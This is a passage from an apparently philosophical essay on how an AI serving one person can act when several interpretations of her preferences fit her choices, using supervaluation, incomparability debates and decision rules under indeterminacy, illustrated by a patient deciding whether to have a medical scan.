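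Mongin showed that such cases are common. In Savage's decision theory, if two people's probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, they will agree for opposite reasons about infinitely many choices. He concluded that an outside observer may share their preference but doesn't have to. An observer who decides in favour of the bridge has to adopt one group's reasons.

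Mongin also considered a weaker principle, on which a shared preference binds the observer only if people rank both the probabilities and the utilities in the same order. An AI couldn't rely on this principle in Ana's case. On both the Doubter and the Unconcerned readings, she thinks the scan is more likely to fail than to help. She most wants to have the scan and benefit, and least wants to have it without benefiting. These rankings are the same on both readings, yet the AI's calculation goes against the preference common to both, because the result depends on how large the probabilities and utilities are.

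Mongin himself rejected the weaker principle on other grounds. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, replacing it afterwards, and each sees only their own. Both then report that the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd than even. Someone who had drawn a black ball would have expected the other ball to be black too, making the total zero, which is even. So both must have drawn white, and an observer who hears both reports knows that the total is two and that their shared judgement is wrong. Similarly, every reading of Ana may attribute to her a belief that the AI knows is false, such as that her train is running.

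Mongin thought that unanimity could be spurious even without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The cynics welcome the first effect but regret the second, because they fear that the poor will demand more say in politics once they are better off. The sentimentalists feel the opposite way about each effect. Both groups support the bridge because they think the gain outweighs the loss, but Mongin again denies that the observer should simply endorse it.

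This case is less of a problem for an AI that serves one person. That person might be read as either a cynic or a sentimentalist, but she prefers the bridge on both readings even when she knows all the facts, and the actual-preference target requires only that. Her reasons would matter if the AI had another option, such as making the poor more comfortable without building a bridge, which she would want on the sentimental reading and oppose on the cynical one.

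### When the utility scale matters

Some disagreements never affect a decision about one person. A change of utility scale, for example, leaves her options in the same order whether their results are certain or risky, so the AI can use any zero and unit.

The scale does matter when an AI has to weigh one person's desires against another's. Williams proves that choices alone can't support such comparisons. Suppose that every interpretation that fits a person's choices is correct, and that Ann in fact wants to go for a walk more than Bob does. Then some correct interpretation of Ann gives the walk utility *a*, and some correct interpretation of Bob gives it a lower utility, *b*. Adding a number *k* greater than *a* − *b* to all of Bob's utilities produces an interpretation that fits his choices just as well, so it is also correct. It gives the walk utility *b* + *k*, which is greater than *a*.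 If *a* is 8 and *b* is 3, for instance, adding 6 raises Bob's utility to 9. It is therefore equally correct that Bob wants the walk more, so there was no fact about who wants it more.

Multiplying a person's utilities has a similar effect on the strength of their preferences. Suppose Ann prefers walking to running by 4 units, Bob prefers running by 2, and they want to exercise together. An AI that adds up their utilities will suggest a walk. If we triple Bob's utilities, he prefers running by 6 and the AI will suggest a run, although neither of them would choose anything differently.

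Williams thinks there are facts about who wants something more, so he concludes that choices alone can't determine desire. His main example is the two men described earlier, one who hates nearly everything and one who enjoys nearly everything, whom he calls Bob and Bob\*. He first imagines two women whose moods change over a week, until one hates nearly everything and the other loves nearly everything. Their behaviour still differs slightly, because one would report liking television less than she used to and the other would report liking it more. Bob and Bob\* have had their different desires from the start, so they don't differ even in this way.

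One common way to compare the strength of people's desires is to give everyone's best outcome a utility of 1 and everyone's worst a utility of 0. Williams objects that this would make the two women's desires equally strong at the end of the week. That is a good objection if you share his view of the women, but someone who doubts there is any fact about whose desires are stronger could still adopt the rule as a convention.

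Whether the difference between Bob and Bob\* matters depends on how the AI divides its help. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) distinguishes comparing how well off two people are from comparing how much each would gain. Bob's utilities differ from Bob\*'s only by a constant, so any improvement raises their utility equally. An AI that adds up gains has no reason to favour either, while one that gives priority to the worse off will favour Bob. If we can set the zero and unit of each person's utility scale separately, neither comparison is meaningful. If the scales share a unit but each has its own zero, we can compare people's gains but not how well off they are.

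As List explains, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure can turn individual utilities into a collective ranking and also meet a few minimal conditions unless it compares utilities between individuals.

List applies Quine's argument about translation to comparisons of utility between people. Evidence alone doesn't settle these comparisons, just as it doesn't settle which translation manual is correct. Translators choose one manual by following long-standing conventions. List thinks we could settle comparisons in a similar way, by giving certain states of affairs a moral significance or by assuming a fixed connection between utility and something we can observe. Neither method is purely empirical. A moral nihilist could accept either as a convention, but the AI's decisions would then depend on that convention as well as on what people want.

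Davidson argued the opposite in *Judging Interpersonal Interests* (1986). He held that an interpreter who follows the principle of charity has already related the other person's values to the interpreter's own before explicitly comparing them, so we don't have to look for a basis for comparison. He granted that the person's behaviour would be just as easy to explain if we changed her utility scale.

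Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, reports Weintraub's objection that interpretation only forces us to give everyone the same scale and doesn't show how intense anyone's preferences are. Rossi, in *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2011), agrees that Davidson's original argument fails but thinks a revised version still counts against the sceptic. Gandjour says Rossi's version assumes that people would form the same preferences in the same circumstances, and objects that this doesn't tell us how to weigh the desires of people in different circumstances.

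Bob and Bob\* are another problem for Rossi, because they have lived in nearly the same circumstances and yet, on Williams's view, one wants almost everything more than the other does. Davidson's argument gives us a reason to start by assuming that other people's desires are about as strong as our own, but it doesn't show that there is a fact about whose desire is stronger when two people's choices match.

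### Options that nobody has had before

Two interpretations of a person may lead an AI to give the same help today but different help once it can do more. Suppose a man expects to live another 60 years. On one interpretation, he values every further year of healthy life equally. On another, he values each of the next 60 years equally and any later years not at all. He has never faced a choice that could give him more than 60 years, so both interpretations fit everything he has done, and an AI would give him the same ordinary medical advice on either.

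Now suppose the AI develops a treatment that gives him an even chance of living another 300 years or dying immediately. If he values every year equally, the treatment is worth 150 years to him, more than the 60 he already expects, so he should take it. If he values only the next 60 years, it is worth only 30, and he should refuse.

Lewis's preference for natural contents doesn't help much here, because wanting to go on living and wanting a normal lifespan are both ordinary desires. The AI could ask the man, but he may never have thought about such gambles, and asking might create a preference instead of revealing one. If he already has a settled attitude to them, his preference is only underdetermined. If he has none, it may be indeterminate, and a mistake could kill him.

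The AI should therefore check everything it could do for a person, not just the choices he already faces. An engineer who checked only ordinary medical decisions would find that the two readings of this man agree, and would need to check again before letting the AI offer him the treatment.

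## Acting on what all admissible interpretations agree on

Even if the readings of Ana disagree about which option is best, they may agree about other comparisons, and an AI could act on that agreement without deciding which reading is right. Philosophers developed a logic for this kind of reasoning to deal with vague words.

Suppose Herbert's hair is thinning and he is a borderline case of baldness. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposed evaluating sentences about him by considering every admissible way of making "bald" precise. We can draw the line at different numbers of hairs, as long as clear cases stay where they are, so that Yul Brynner counts as bald and Mick Jagger doesn't. A sentence is true if it is true wherever we draw the line, false if it is false wherever we draw it, and otherwise neither. "Herbert is bald" is therefore neither true nor false. But "Herbert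 is bald or he isn't" is true, because every line puts him on one side or the other. Philosophers call this method *supervaluation*.

Fine showed why we can't use a simpler theory that gives borderline sentences a third value, "indefinite", and works out the value of a longer sentence from the values of its parts. Suppose a coloured blob is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is indefinite, because it only repeats an indefinite sentence. "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because nothing can be both. Yet each joins two indefinite sentences with "and", so the simpler theory would have to give them the same value. Supervaluation gives the right answer for both, because no admissible way of making the two words precise together allows the blob to be both pink and red.

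To apply the method to preferences, we replace the ways of drawing a line with admissible interpretations. "Ana values the benefit of a test at 100" is true on the Doubter and Procrastinator readings and false on the Unconcerned reading, so overall it is neither true nor false. "Ana distrusts tests, cares little about their benefit, or neglects her future" is true on all three readings, so an AI can rely on it, though not on any of its parts alone.

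Supervaluationists can also reply to Williamson's argument that denying a borderline sentence any truth value leads to a contradiction. Fine had answered a similar argument by distinguishing two senses of "true". Every sentence about Herbert's baldness is true or false relative to a particular way of drawing the line. If "true" means true on every way of drawing the line, some sentences are neither, but then "A or B" can be true when neither A nor B is. This is odd, though Fine points out that ambiguous sentences already work like this. If John went to the river but not to the moneylender, "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both meanings of "bank", though neither half is.

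### What Ana determinately prefers

Ana determinately prefers x to y if and only if every admissible utility function, combined with the AI's own probability estimates, ranks x above y. Here are her three options again, along with a fourth in which the hospital rebooks the same scan at a distant site. The journey would lower her utility by a further 2 on every reading.

| Option | Doubter | Unconcerned | Procrastinator |
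|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 17 | −1 | 17 |
| Home test | 10.6 | −0.2 | 10.6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebooked scan | 15 | −3 | 15 |

The scan, the home test and doing nothing are unranked against one another, because the Unconcerned reading reverses their order under the other two readings. Ana has only one determinate preference here, for the scan over the rebooked scan, which is worth 2 less on every reading. The AI should therefore never book the distant site while the nearer one is available. But the rebooked scan is unranked against doing nothing, since it is worth 15 more on two readings and 3 less on the other. The AI can't choose among the three original options by agreement alone, so it needs a further rule.

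Determinate preference is a strict partial order. Ana can't determinately prefer an option to itself, because no utility function ranks anything above itself. If she determinately prefers x to y and y to z, then every admissible utility function ranks x above y and y above z, and so ranks x above z. The order is partial because it can leave pairs unranked. Admitting another utility function can remove determinate preferences but not add them, so an AI that rules out few utility functions will find less agreement to act on.

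We can also start from a partial ranking and work back to a set of utility functions. The standard expected utility theorem assumes that a person can rank any two gambles. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, dropped this assumption but kept transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence requires that if she finds one gamble at least as good as another, she still does after we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with any third gamble. Continuity requires that if two sequences of gambles each approach a limit, and she finds each gamble in the first at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then she finds the first limit at least as good as the second.

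They proved that, under these axioms and a technical condition that always holds when there are finitely many prizes, some set of utility functions represents her ranking, meaning that she finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. One gamble can then be strictly better than another even if they tie on some of the functions, whereas Ana determinately prefers an option only if every function ranks it higher. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, identified the rankings that a suitable set of functions can represent under this stricter requirement.

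More than one set of functions can represent the same ranking. We can change the scale of any function in the set, or add a weighted average of its members, without changing the ranking its members share. Suppose we admit a fourth reading, on which Ana values the benefit at 55. An option that beats another when the benefit is worth 10 and when it is worth 100 also beats it at every value in between, so her determinate preferences stay the same. An engineer who knows only those preferences can't tell whether the intermediate readings are admissible, but some rules for choosing among unranked options depend on whether they are.

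The theorem concerns gambles with known probabilities. It suits the AI's comparison of Ana's options, which uses a single set of estimates, but it doesn't help an interpreter who still has to work out what she believes.

### Why unranked options are not tied

Unranked options need not be equally good. The original scan is determinately better for Ana than the rebooked one, but it isn't determinately better than doing nothing. If the rebooked scan and doing nothing were determinately equally good, the original scan would be determinately better than both. So it isn't determinate that the rebooked scan and doing nothing are equally good, and in fact they aren't equally good on any reading.

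Philosophers call this the *small-improvement argument*. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, contrasts it with a real tie, such as the choice between donating by Visa and donating by Mastercard. If using Visa adds half a per cent to the donation, the donor should clearly use Visa. But suppose someone could meet an urgent need in her home village only by failing to repay a debt. If she can't decide between helping and repaying, an extra half a per cent for the village probably won't settle it.

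A larger improvement, worth more than 1, would make the scan determinately better than doing nothing, because the scan is worth −1 on the Unconcerned reading. An AI that treated unranked options as ties would count any improvement as enough. Making several choices in a row carries another danger, because such an AI might switch from the scan to doing nothing, and later from doing nothing to the rebooked scan.

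### Indeterminate or incomparable?

People often confuse the claim that it is indeterminate which option is better for Ana with the claim that neither option is better for her. The second claim is false on every reading of Ana, because on each one either the scan is better than doing nothing or the reverse. It is therefore determinate that one option is better, but indeterminate which.

Two options are incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Two careers may be incomparable for someone choosing between them. If she neither prefers one career nor is indifferent between them under every admissible interpretation, then it is determinate that she has no preference.

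An AI that stores only the partial ranking may confuse these cases, because the same pairs can be unranked in both. Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, discuss the economist Amartya Sen's proposal to rank one distribution of income as more unequal than another when all the relevant measures of inequality agree. If the measures disagree, the combined ranking doesn't place one above the other. Under supervaluation, this doesn't make it true that the first distribution is *not* more unequal, because that claim is also true only if all the measures agree on it.

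Philosophers have long disputed which description fits people's hard choices. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, compares an adventurous career with a secure one and varies the secure one's salary. The secure career is better if its salary is very high and worse if its salary is very low. In between, there may be a range of salaries for which nothing determines which career is better. Broome calls the indeterminacy *hard* (incomparability) if it is false throughout this range that either career is better, and *soft* (vagueness) if it is neither true nor false.

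Broome argues that a range of incomparable salaries cannot have vague edges, though we might expect it to, since it is hard to believe that one extra pound makes the secure career better. His *collapsing principle* says that, for any two options x and y, if "y is better" is false and "x is better" is not false, then x is better. At a vague upper edge, it would be false that the adventurous career is better, because that is false throughout the range and above it. It would not be false that the secure career is better, because that would be vague. The principle then implies that the secure career is better, so the salary is not at a vague edge. Incomparability would therefore need sharp edges. If we find sharp edges implausible, we should conclude that the whole range is vague.

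To defend the principle, Broome imagines naming a suburb of Canberra after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye is greater but not false that Exe is, we should choose Exe without hesitating. Broome thinks the choice could be this obvious only if Exe were greater. But we might choose Exe simply because nobody could truly say that Wye deserved the honour more.

The principle also leads to trouble in simple cases. Suppose the rules for a grant favour young applicants, and two applicants are equal except in age. The first is a borderline case of being young and the second is clearly not young. It is false that the second is better qualified, but not false that the first is. The principle therefore implies that the first is better qualified, and so that she counts as young, which contradicts the assumption that she is a borderline case. *A more plausible collapsing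 principle* (Herlitz and Andersson, 2018) proposes a weaker version to avoid the usual counterexamples. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* (2009) also questions Broome's argument, and describes a formal model that allows for both incommensurability and vagueness.

In *The possibility of parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being *on a par*. She argues by elimination, trying to show that hard choices aren't cases of ignorance, incomparability or vagueness.

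Chang's argument against incomparability uses a chain of small improvements. We start with a secure career that pays so little that it is clearly worse than the adventurous one, then raise the salary a little at a time. Chang thinks a small raise can't make two comparable careers incomparable. So they must still be comparable in the middle of the range, where neither is better and they aren't equal. Piggins and Salles point out that this closely resembles the old paradox in which adding one grain of sand never makes a heap, so ten thousand grains are not a heap. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) argues that Chang's argument fails because "comparable" is vague, which Chang denies.

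Chang grants that the small-improvement argument is consistent with vagueness, so she argues against vagueness separately in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* She observes that if a man is borderline bald, we can settle whether he is bald by stipulating that he is. But if we stipulate that banking is a better career than interior design, how the two compare remains an open question. She calls this *resolutional remainder*.

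Williams replies that Chang's examples of vagueness have too little at stake. He imagines a machine that scrambles a woman, Alpha, until it is indeterminate whether she is Omega, the person who comes out. Beforehand, someone offers Alpha a holiday on condition that Omega does hard labour later. If Alpha is Omega, she will do the labour herself, but otherwise she is making somebody else do it for her holiday. Even if Alpha decides that she is Omega and accepts, she may go on wondering whether she did wrong. Williams says this is because her decision is arbitrary. Someone else could have reached the opposite conclusion in the same way, so she has to regard her own method as unreliable.

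Chang answers that resolutional remainder is not a feeling and doesn't depend on the stakes. If a teacher arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's, she hasn't settled how they compare, even though little depends on it. This is a fair reply to Williams, because explaining why someone worries doesn't explain why a question remains open. But Chang's contrast with baldness is less clear than it seems. Stipulating that Herbert counts as bald changes how we use the word, without showing that he was bald in the earlier sense. Similarly, an AI that stipulates that Ana is the Doubter adopts a description of her without discovering what she wants.

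An AI can leave the general dispute open, but it should work out whether the person it serves has an indeterminate preference or no preference. If her preference is indeterminate, a further accepted constraint might settle it. Excluding the Unconcerned reading, for example, would make the scan determinately best for Ana. If she has no preference under any admissible interpretation, ruling out more interpretations won't produce one, and an AI that chose an option and called it what she wanted would misreport her preferences.

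### Unambiguous choice in economics

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a similar approach to inconsistent choices in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). People often choose differently because of features that seem irrelevant to their welfare, such as the order in which they see the options. In Bernheim and Rangel's *unambiguous choice relation*, x ranks above y if a person never chooses y when x is available, in any of the situations that count. This doesn't require identifying which of her choices reveal her true preferences. The diner picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. If she never picks a stale roll when either is available, both rank above the roll, but neither ranks above the other.

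They proved that this relation never forms a cycle, as long as the person chooses something from every finite set of options. Suppose x ranked above y, y above z, and z above x. Given all three, she couldn't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available, so she would have nothing left to choose. Unlike a determinate preference, however, the relation doesn't have to be transitive. They also proved that no other relation can rank more pairs without sometimes ranking an available option above the one she chose.

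The common criticism is that the relation leaves too many options unranked. If the diner once takes the roll because she mistakes it for a pastry, cake no longer ranks above the roll. Bernheim and Rangel would leave out choices in which people misunderstand their options, as when an American visitor to London looks the wrong way before stepping into the road. Leaving out more choices can produce a fuller ranking, but the ranking then depends more on someone's judgment of what counts as a misunderstanding.

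In Ana's case, the relation ranks options that it should leave unranked. She always turns down the scan, so the relation places doing nothing unambiguously above it, whereas determinate preference doesn't rank the two. We could exclude choices that depend on false beliefs, but her refusal depends on a false belief under the Doubter reading and not under the Unconcerned reading. We would therefore have to interpret her before we knew which of her choices to count.

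### Incomplete preferences in AI systems

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually requires a person to say which of two answers is better. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that she can't report that two answers are incomparable to her. She may instead choose at random, and so choose differently when she sees the same pair again. They prove that she will then look partly irrational to a system that assumes she can rank everything.

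This could make the system less safe. In their model, an assistant always remains under the supervision of a fully rational person, but it can remain under the supervision of someone who makes mistakes only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. They conclude that an assistant should allow for incomplete preferences, so that it doesn't treat a person's lack of a preference as a mistake.

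Letting people answer "I can't compare these" would be a simple improvement, but it wouldn't help with Ana. On all three readings, her own beliefs and way of choosing lead her to prefer staying at home to the scan, so she would have no reason to give that answer. She would also never reverse her choice, so her data would look like that of someone with a firm preference. The AI finds that the scan and doing nothing are unranked only when it compares the readings using its own estimates.

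Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't identify hard choices because their designers build them to optimise. Some agents give each objective a weight and add up the results, which ranks every pair of options. Others list the options for which no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. That list can't distinguish hard choices from easy ones, since it could include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and nobody would find that choice hard. The list also can't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones.

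Wang suggests an ensemble as a possible remedy. For Ana, the ensemble could have one member for each admissible reading, and the AI could report which pairs the members rank differently. This would be easy to program once we had the readings. A single utility function could not replace the ensemble. Dubra and colleagues show that, under their axioms, one function can agree with all of a person's strict preferences and indifferences. But it will also rank the pairs she leaves unranked, so we can't tell from it which pairs those were.

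Wang also doubts that current agents could resolve hard choices once they had identified them. People can deliberate until they form a new preference, but an agent would need the autonomy to modify its own objectives. Without it, the agent could only pick arbitrarily. An AI that serves Ana has a further reason not to form a new preference on her behalf, which is that she wouldn't actually have that preference.

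### When "admissible" is vague too

Fine recognised that it can be vague which ways of making a word precise are admissible. If James has slightly less hair than Herbert, it may be unclear whether James is a borderline case of baldness or simply bald. Similarly, it may be unclear whether an interpretation of a person, such as the Unconcerned reading, fits the person as well as its rivals.

If we admit the Unconcerned reading, Ana's three original options are unranked. If we exclude it, the scan is determinately best, followed by the home test and then doing nothing. So if it is indeterminate whether the reading is admissible, it is indeterminate whether she determinately prefers the scan. The AI could admit every borderline reading and act only on the preferences that remain. But it may be vague which readings are borderline. Each time we widen the set, fewer preferences may remain determinate,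 so someone has to decide where to stop.

An engineer can often avoid having to fix the exact boundary by calculating where it would make a difference. If Ana values the benefit at *v*, the scan is worth 0.2*v* − 3 and the home test is worth 0.12*v* − 1.4. The scan is better than doing nothing if *v* is above 15, and better than the home test if *v* is above 20. If all the readings, including the borderline ones, put *v* at 30 or more, the scan is determinately best wherever we draw the boundary. The boundary also makes no difference if readings with *v* at 10 and at 100 are both clearly admissible, because the options are then unranked. But if the clearly admissible readings all put *v* above 20 and a borderline one puts it at 10, the AI can't tell whether the scan is determinately best until someone decides whether to admit that reading.

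## Choosing once when the interpretations disagree

Ana has no determinate preference among the scan, the home test and doing nothing, so the AI needs some other way to choose between them.

### The Cabinet

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) looks for a way to make such choices. Williams's main example is the machine from his reply to Chang, which makes it indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. He takes it from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who called it the Cabinet. Alpha knows beforehand what the machine does and cares only about what happens to herself. A broker offers her an investment that costs $100 now and will pay Omega thousands. If she refuses, she can spend the $100 on a last party.

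Williams gives Alpha's life up to the Cabinet a value of −100. He adds 100 for the years afterwards if she is there to live them, another 100 if she is there to enjoy the riches, and 10 for the party.

| | Alpha is Omega | Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

Suppose first that the machine works by chance and is equally likely to leave Alpha unharmed or to destroy her and produce somebody else. Investing then has an expected utility of 0, compared with −40 for rejecting, so she should invest.

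Alpha can't do this sum if it is indeterminate whether she is Omega, because the sum needs a probability that she survives. In the chance version, the machine supplies one. In the Cabinet, she may know where every particle will end up, so there is no unknown fact left for her to assign a probability to. The four utilities stay the same, but she has no weights to average them with. An AI that averaged the three readings of Ana equally would value the scan at 11, the home test at 7 and doing nothing at 0. But if Ana's attitude is indeterminate, those weights of one third aren't probabilities.

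To see what Alpha might do instead, Williams imagines making the offer many times to duplicates of her and varying the prize. He describes four patterns of response:

- *Universal acceptance.* She always invests, however small the prize.
- *Universal rejection.* She never invests, however large the prize.
- *Threshold.* She invests if the prize is above a certain size and refuses if it is below.
- *Inconstancy.* She sometimes invests and sometimes refuses, even when the prize is the same.

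Williams favours inconstancy and argues for it by elimination, assuming that Alpha should care about Omega as she cares about herself if and only if Omega is Alpha. If she is right to refuse every prize, she shouldn't care about Omega in that way, so Omega isn't her. If she is right to accept every prize, Omega is her. Either way, the question of whether Omega is Alpha would have an answer, and we assumed that it doesn't. A threshold makes sense if Alpha is merely ignorant of the answer, or if "Alpha is Omega" can be true to a degree. Williams thinks that people who reject both ideas are left with inconstancy, though he offers this as a reason to explore the view, not as a proof.

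A threshold causes a similar problem in Ana's case. With a dread of 3, the readings disagree about the scan whenever its chance of helping is between 0.03 and 0.3. Suppose an engineer tells the AI to book the scan if that chance is above 0.1. The AI will then act as if the benefit were worth 30 to Ana, because 0.1 times 30 is 3. None of the three readings gives the benefit that value, so the engineer has made up a fact about what Ana wants.

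### Caprice and Randomize

Williams calls each admissible way of settling an indeterminate question a *sharpening*. Alpha has two, one on which she is Omega and one on which she isn't. Under the rule he calls Caprice, a name he takes from the philosopher Brian Weatherson, an option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one sharpening. Alpha may therefore invest or refuse. If we treat the readings of Ana as sharpenings, the AI may book the scan or do nothing.

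Under Caprice, Alpha could follow the same sharpening every time, and an AI could treat Ana as the Doubter in every decision it makes for her. Lennertz (2022) raises a difficulty for a comparable policy about belief. If a person whose confidence is supposed to be imprecise must always act on one precise level of confidence, it is unclear in what sense her confidence is still imprecise. Likewise, an AI that always treats Ana as the Doubter has adopted that reading for every practical purpose, even if its designers list two others.

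Williams added a rule called Randomize to exclude such fixed habits. If investing is best on a proportion *k* of the sharpenings, Alpha should choose arbitrarily, with a chance *k* of investing. The scan is best on two of Ana's three readings, so if all three count equally, the AI should have a two-thirds chance of booking it.

This makes the AI's behaviour depend on how we count the readings. If we admit the fourth reading, on which Ana values the benefit at 55, the chance of booking rises to three-quarters, although that reading changes none of her determinate preferences. Williams supposes that the sharpenings come with a measure of their relative size, but nobody has supplied one for interpretations of people, and it is hard to say where such weights would come from. Randomize can also be insensitive to how much good an option does. If the only alternative is to do nothing, the AI is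 just as likely to book a scan with a 0.04 chance of helping as one with a 0.29 chance, because each is better than nothing on the same two readings.

Williams distinguishes choosing at random from choosing to toss a coin. Suppose someone offers Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 unit, to let a fair coin decide whether she invests. Tossing the coin is worth 56 if she is Omega, which is less than the 100 from investing, and −94 if she isn't, which is less than the −90 from refusing. It is best on neither sharpening, so Caprice forbids it. Yet Randomize requires her to pick between investing and refusing at random, perhaps with the same chances as the coin. Williams accepts this result. He thinks that picking at random is a way of making up one's mind, just as deciding quickly is, while someone who tosses a coin is trying to stay neutral. The difference affects her later choices, because his theory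 requires a series of choices to be consistent.

This distinction is hard to apply to software. An engineer who programs the AI to draw a random number and book Ana's scan two times in three seems to have chosen a lottery. The lottery is worse than the scan on the Doubter reading and worse than doing nothing on the Unconcerned reading, so Caprice forbids the engineer to choose it. To follow Randomize, she would have to claim that the AI makes the choice and that the random number is only part of how it decides.

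### Three kinds of theory

In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams (2017) uses an ambiguous promise to compare his theory with its rivals. Suppose you ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised to. You remember exactly what you said to her at a party, but your words were ambiguous and you were fairly drunk, so it is a borderline case of promising. It is then indeterminate whether you ought to vote for her. Williams was writing about morality, but an AI whose target is Ana's preferences is in much the same position, because it is indeterminate which option the target requires.

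One approach is to treat indeterminacy as uncertainty. You are then unsure whether you promised, and Alpha may do her sum after all. A considerable advantage is that this needs no new theory of choice. The main problem is that someone who knows there is no fact of the matter has nothing to find out, so it is odd to call her uncertain. The approach also treats hard choices as ties, but a small improvement to one option should break a tie, and it often doesn't settle a hard choice.

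Williamson avoids the oddity by insisting that there is a fact, but Williams thinks Williamson's view works badly for moral words, because it requires a vague word's boundary to move whenever usage changes slightly. The word "permissible" seems to keep its reference when usage changes. If another community applied it to quite different acts, we would think they disagreed with us about what is permissible, not that they were talking about something else. Williams therefore prefers the version from Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron, who treat indeterminacy as a basic feature of the world and still think ordinary uncertainty is the right attitude to it.

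We could revise the theory of truth and say that a borderline claim is neither true nor false, both true and false, or true to some degree. The first two kinds of theory are hard to use for deciding what to do. Suppose you have promised something blue to a bower bird, which loves blue things, and you can bring either a blue spoon or a fork whose colour is between blue and green. Surely you should bring the spoon. But if the claim that you may bring the fork is neither true nor false, or both, then under the only workable versions of these theories you may bring either.

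Degrees of truth work better, because you can choose the option that is permissible to the highest degree, which is the spoon. Williams concedes that a similar rule for ordinary uncertainty, to do whatever is most likely to be right, is known to fail. In the usual counterexample, a doctor has one drug that will partly relieve a patient and two others she can't tell apart, one that will cure him and one that will kill him. She should give the first drug, even though it is certainly not the best. To apply the rule to Ana, an engineer would also need a number for how true each reading is.

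Williams's own theory keeps classical logic and lets you make up your mind. You judge that what you said was a promise, or that it wasn't, and vote accordingly. Your choice is permissible as long as it isn't determinately wrong. Williams argues that nobody can criticize the choice without taking a side. Anyone who blames you for voting for Mary has to claim that you didn't promise, which is as groundless as your claim that you did.

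The main drawback is that you settle a serious question by a method that could as easily have led you to the opposite answer. Williams regards this as a fault in the agent, not the act, since an unreliable coffee machine can still make good coffee. He applies this to the spoon and the fork. Bringing either is permissible, but a good agent avoids relying on groundless judgements when she can, so she brings the spoon.

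If an interpretationist is right that nothing settles what Ana wants, the AI can't use Williamson's version of the uncertainty approach. It could use Barnes and Cameron's version, but it would still need probabilities for the interpretations, which her behaviour doesn't provide. Williams's theory determines which options are permissible without using probabilities. This makes it easier to apply, but it gives the AI much less guidance.

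### Whether the AI may compromise

Caprice gives the same verdicts as E-admissibility, a rule that the philosopher Isaac Levi developed for people whose evidence doesn't support a single probability function. Levi's full theory adds a cautious rule for choosing among the options that E-admissibility permits. The statistician Peter Walley defended a more permissive rule, maximality, which excludes an option only if a single rival beats it on every admissible interpretation.

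The two rules differ on Ana's home test. On every reading, its value lies between that of the scan and that of doing nothing, so it is never best and E-admissibility excludes it. But neither alternative is better than the home test on all three readings, so maximality permits it. The rules can differ only when there are at least three options. With two, an option that isn't worse on every reading is at least as good as the other on some reading, so both rules permit it.

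Williams sides with E-admissibility. He imagines a patient on the borderline between life and death, whose doctors can give him an excellent but expensive treatment, a cheap and mediocre one, or none. If the doctors didn't know whether the patient was alive, the cheap treatment might be a sensible hedge, because it could help him without wasting much money that other patients need. But if it is indeterminate whether he is alive, the cheap treatment is not best on either sharpening. Williams concludes that acting under indeterminacy "does not tolerate compromise", so the doctors must give him either the expensive treatment or nothing.

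This conclusion is uncomfortable, but the actual-preference target gives it some support. If the AI is to satisfy Ana's preferences as far as possible, the home test determinately fails to do so, because on every reading some other option would satisfy them better. A critic can point this out without choosing between the readings, so the home test lacks the immunity that Williams claims for the scan and for doing nothing.

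A defender of maximality can answer that the AI may reasonably stand by its choice until the critic names a better option. If the critic names the scan, he must reject the Unconcerned reading, and if he says the AI should have done nothing, he must reject the other two. Whether the critic or the defender has the stronger case depends on whether the target tells the AI to do what is best for Ana or only to avoid what is determinately worse. The target is usually stated as satisfying preferences as fully as possible, which suggests that the AI should do what is best.

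### Averages of readings

The home test can be best if we also allow averages of the readings. Suppose we weight the Doubter reading's utilities by 0.05 and the Unconcerned reading's by 0.95. The home test then scores 0.34, the scan scores −0.1 and doing nothing scores 0. On this average Ana values the benefit at 14.5, and the home test is best whenever that value is between about 11.7 and 20. E-admissibility therefore excludes the home test if the set contains only the three readings, but permits it if the set also contains their averages.

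Levi thought that a set of probability functions should always include the averages of its members. Williams calls this requirement "utterly ad hoc" for indeterminacy. In his example, it is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega, but no admissible way of settling the question makes her one-twentieth Omega.

Ana's case is different, because a person can value her health at 14.5 as well as at 10 or 100. The average might therefore be an interpretation of Ana, but only if it fits her choices. If we average the believed chances with the same weights, the resulting woman thinks tests are 0.955 times as likely to help as they really are. She would put the home test's benefit at about 1.66, which is more than its dread of 1.4, and accept it. Ana declined it, so this average is not an interpretation of her. To fit Ana's choices, a woman who values her health at 14.5 must think tests are only about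 0.69 times as likely to help as they are. This interpretation, in which Ana mildly doubts tests, predicts her choices about them as well as the other three do.

We stipulated that Ana has only three admissible readings. For a real woman, the engineer should also expect intermediate readings, because distrust and lack of concern both come in degrees, and she should test each one as she tested the others. If a reading on which the woman has mild doubts passes, the home test is permissible under either rule, and the engineer doesn't need a general principle about averages.

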